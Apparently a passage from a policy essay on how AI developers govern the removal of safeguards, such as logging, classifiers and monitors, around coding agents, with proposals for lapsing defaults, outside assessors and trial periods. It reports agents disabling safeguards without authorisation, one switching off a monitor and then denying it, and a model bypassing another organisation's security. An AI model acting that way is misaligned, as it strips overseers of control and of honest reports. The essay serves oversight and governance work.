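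Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to speed up a slow task, and the agent turns off logging because writing the log takes time. The engineer has approved a faster task and has never thought about the log. Three rules would deal with this:

- The agent's account has no permission to change any safeguard that applies to it.
- Only a named person can approve a removal, in a message that names the safeguard. "Do whatever you need to" doesn't count.
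- The agent stops if the settings of its safeguards differ from the version in the safety case.

The first rule provides most of the protection, but it can fail, as OpenAI's containment did twice in 2026. The third rule then limits the damage, provided that the check runs somewhere the agent can't reach. It also makes the agent's permission to run lapse by default. Any difference stops the agent, so nobody has to meet to decide whether the change was material.

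If a company's agents often need to edit settings files to maintain its infrastructure, the company has reason to keep the safeguard settings somewhere else. When a task requires changing those settings, an agent can draft the change for a person to approve. These requests have to be rare enough that the person reads them properly, unlike the ordinary prompts that engineers approve without looking.

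It is unclear whether the law would require developers to report such a case. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that openly switched off a monitor would probably not meet this definition, since it deceived nobody. The agent that denied doing so did deceive someone, but only after it had weakened the monitoring. OpenAI disclosed both incidents anyway. Open removal is just as serious for a safety case, so a better rule would require developers to report whenever a model disables a safeguard without authorisation, whether or not it lies about it.

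Lehane proposes a different kind of disclosure duty. OpenAI supports prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model bypasses without permission, if the model also materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or information. That would have helped Hugging Face, but it wouldn't cover an agent that weakened only its own developer's monitoring.

### Outside assessors

If developers decide for themselves which removals are important, an outside assessor could check those decisions, but how much this helps depends on what the assessor sees. A finished safety report shows which safeguards the company says it has. To find removals, an assessor needs to see the settings, their change records and the list of exemptions, and to talk to the people who use the systems.

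This kind of access has grown quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

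When safeguards are removed, the most important limit on an assessor is the agreed scope of the review. An assessor who covered only what Anthropic's first Risk Report covered would have missed the gap on the contractor platforms, so the scope should include any route by which people or agents reach a model. Delaying publication does less harm, as long as the assessor can warn the company's leaders at once.

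OpenAI's agreements followed a dispute about whether it would allow such access. A week after the company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety teams, they wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors, and they urged it to keep a promise of employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September.

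They had an obvious stake in the dispute, and the letter gives only their side of the dismissals. The agreement with METR suggests that their worst fear has not come true, although access within an agreed scope may be less than Altman promised. Korbak and colleagues make a broader and stronger point when they write that unclear rules about what staff may say, and to whom, were making their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. A safety case that stands until someone objects depends on people who are willing to object. The staff who work most closely with a safeguard are usually the first to know that it is off, and if they keep quiet, an assessor may never learn what to ask about. A lapsing default is less vulnerable to this problem because the system stays off if nobody speaks up.

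The supply of good assessors is another limit. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic says that broader outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. Lehane backs two California bills that would also help: SB 813, which would let the state designate qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set rules for AI auditors' registration and independence. Neither bill guarantees that an assessor will look at changes between yearly reviews. Developers could also automatically notify the assessor of every safeguard removal, which takes almost no time once their settings are under version control.

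### Whether strict review discourages new safeguards

Supporters of a lapsing default tend to overlook that a team will hesitate to add safeguards if every safeguard in the safety case is hard to remove. Suppose an engineer at the example company wants to try a second classifier. If it annoys everyone, removing it will take a dissent, a review and perhaps a week without the agent. The engineer may decide not to try it, and the company will then be less safe than under looser rules.

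Anthropic made a similar argument about its own policy. Under the old version, admitting that a model had reached a higher capability level would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that, in Anthropic's view, this gave the company an incentive not to admit it. Teams could similarly leave useful safeguards out of the safety case to stay free to change them. Anthropic's argument deserves some suspicion because the company was explaining why it had loosened its own rules. The incentive is real, but it is much harder to say how often it changes what engineers do.

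A trial period would remove most of the problem. The company could run the second classifier for, say, three months without counting it in the safety case, and could drop it freely during that time. When the trial ended, the company would either remove the classifier or add it to the safety case and follow the stricter rules from then on. A deadline is important because people come to rely on a safeguard whether or not the safety case mentions it.

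Removing a safeguard can be unsafe even if the safety case gives it no credit. If the second classifier has been stopping dangerous commands, the sandbox has had fewer to contain, so its clean record for those months is weaker evidence that it works. Before ending the trial, staff should switch that classifier off in a copy of the system and test the sandbox again, which takes about an afternoon.

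Developers also have a reason to add safeguards despite strict rules on removing them. Once a developer's models are too strong for an inability argument, it needs safeguards it can cite in its safety case before it can release anything. A developer in that position will accept strict removal rules in order to release. The rules probably discourage small, optional safeguards most, since no release depends on them, and for these the trial period is the right answer. If the safety case relies heavily on a classifier or sandbox, the company would have to build it anyway, and making it hard to remove adds little burden by comparison.
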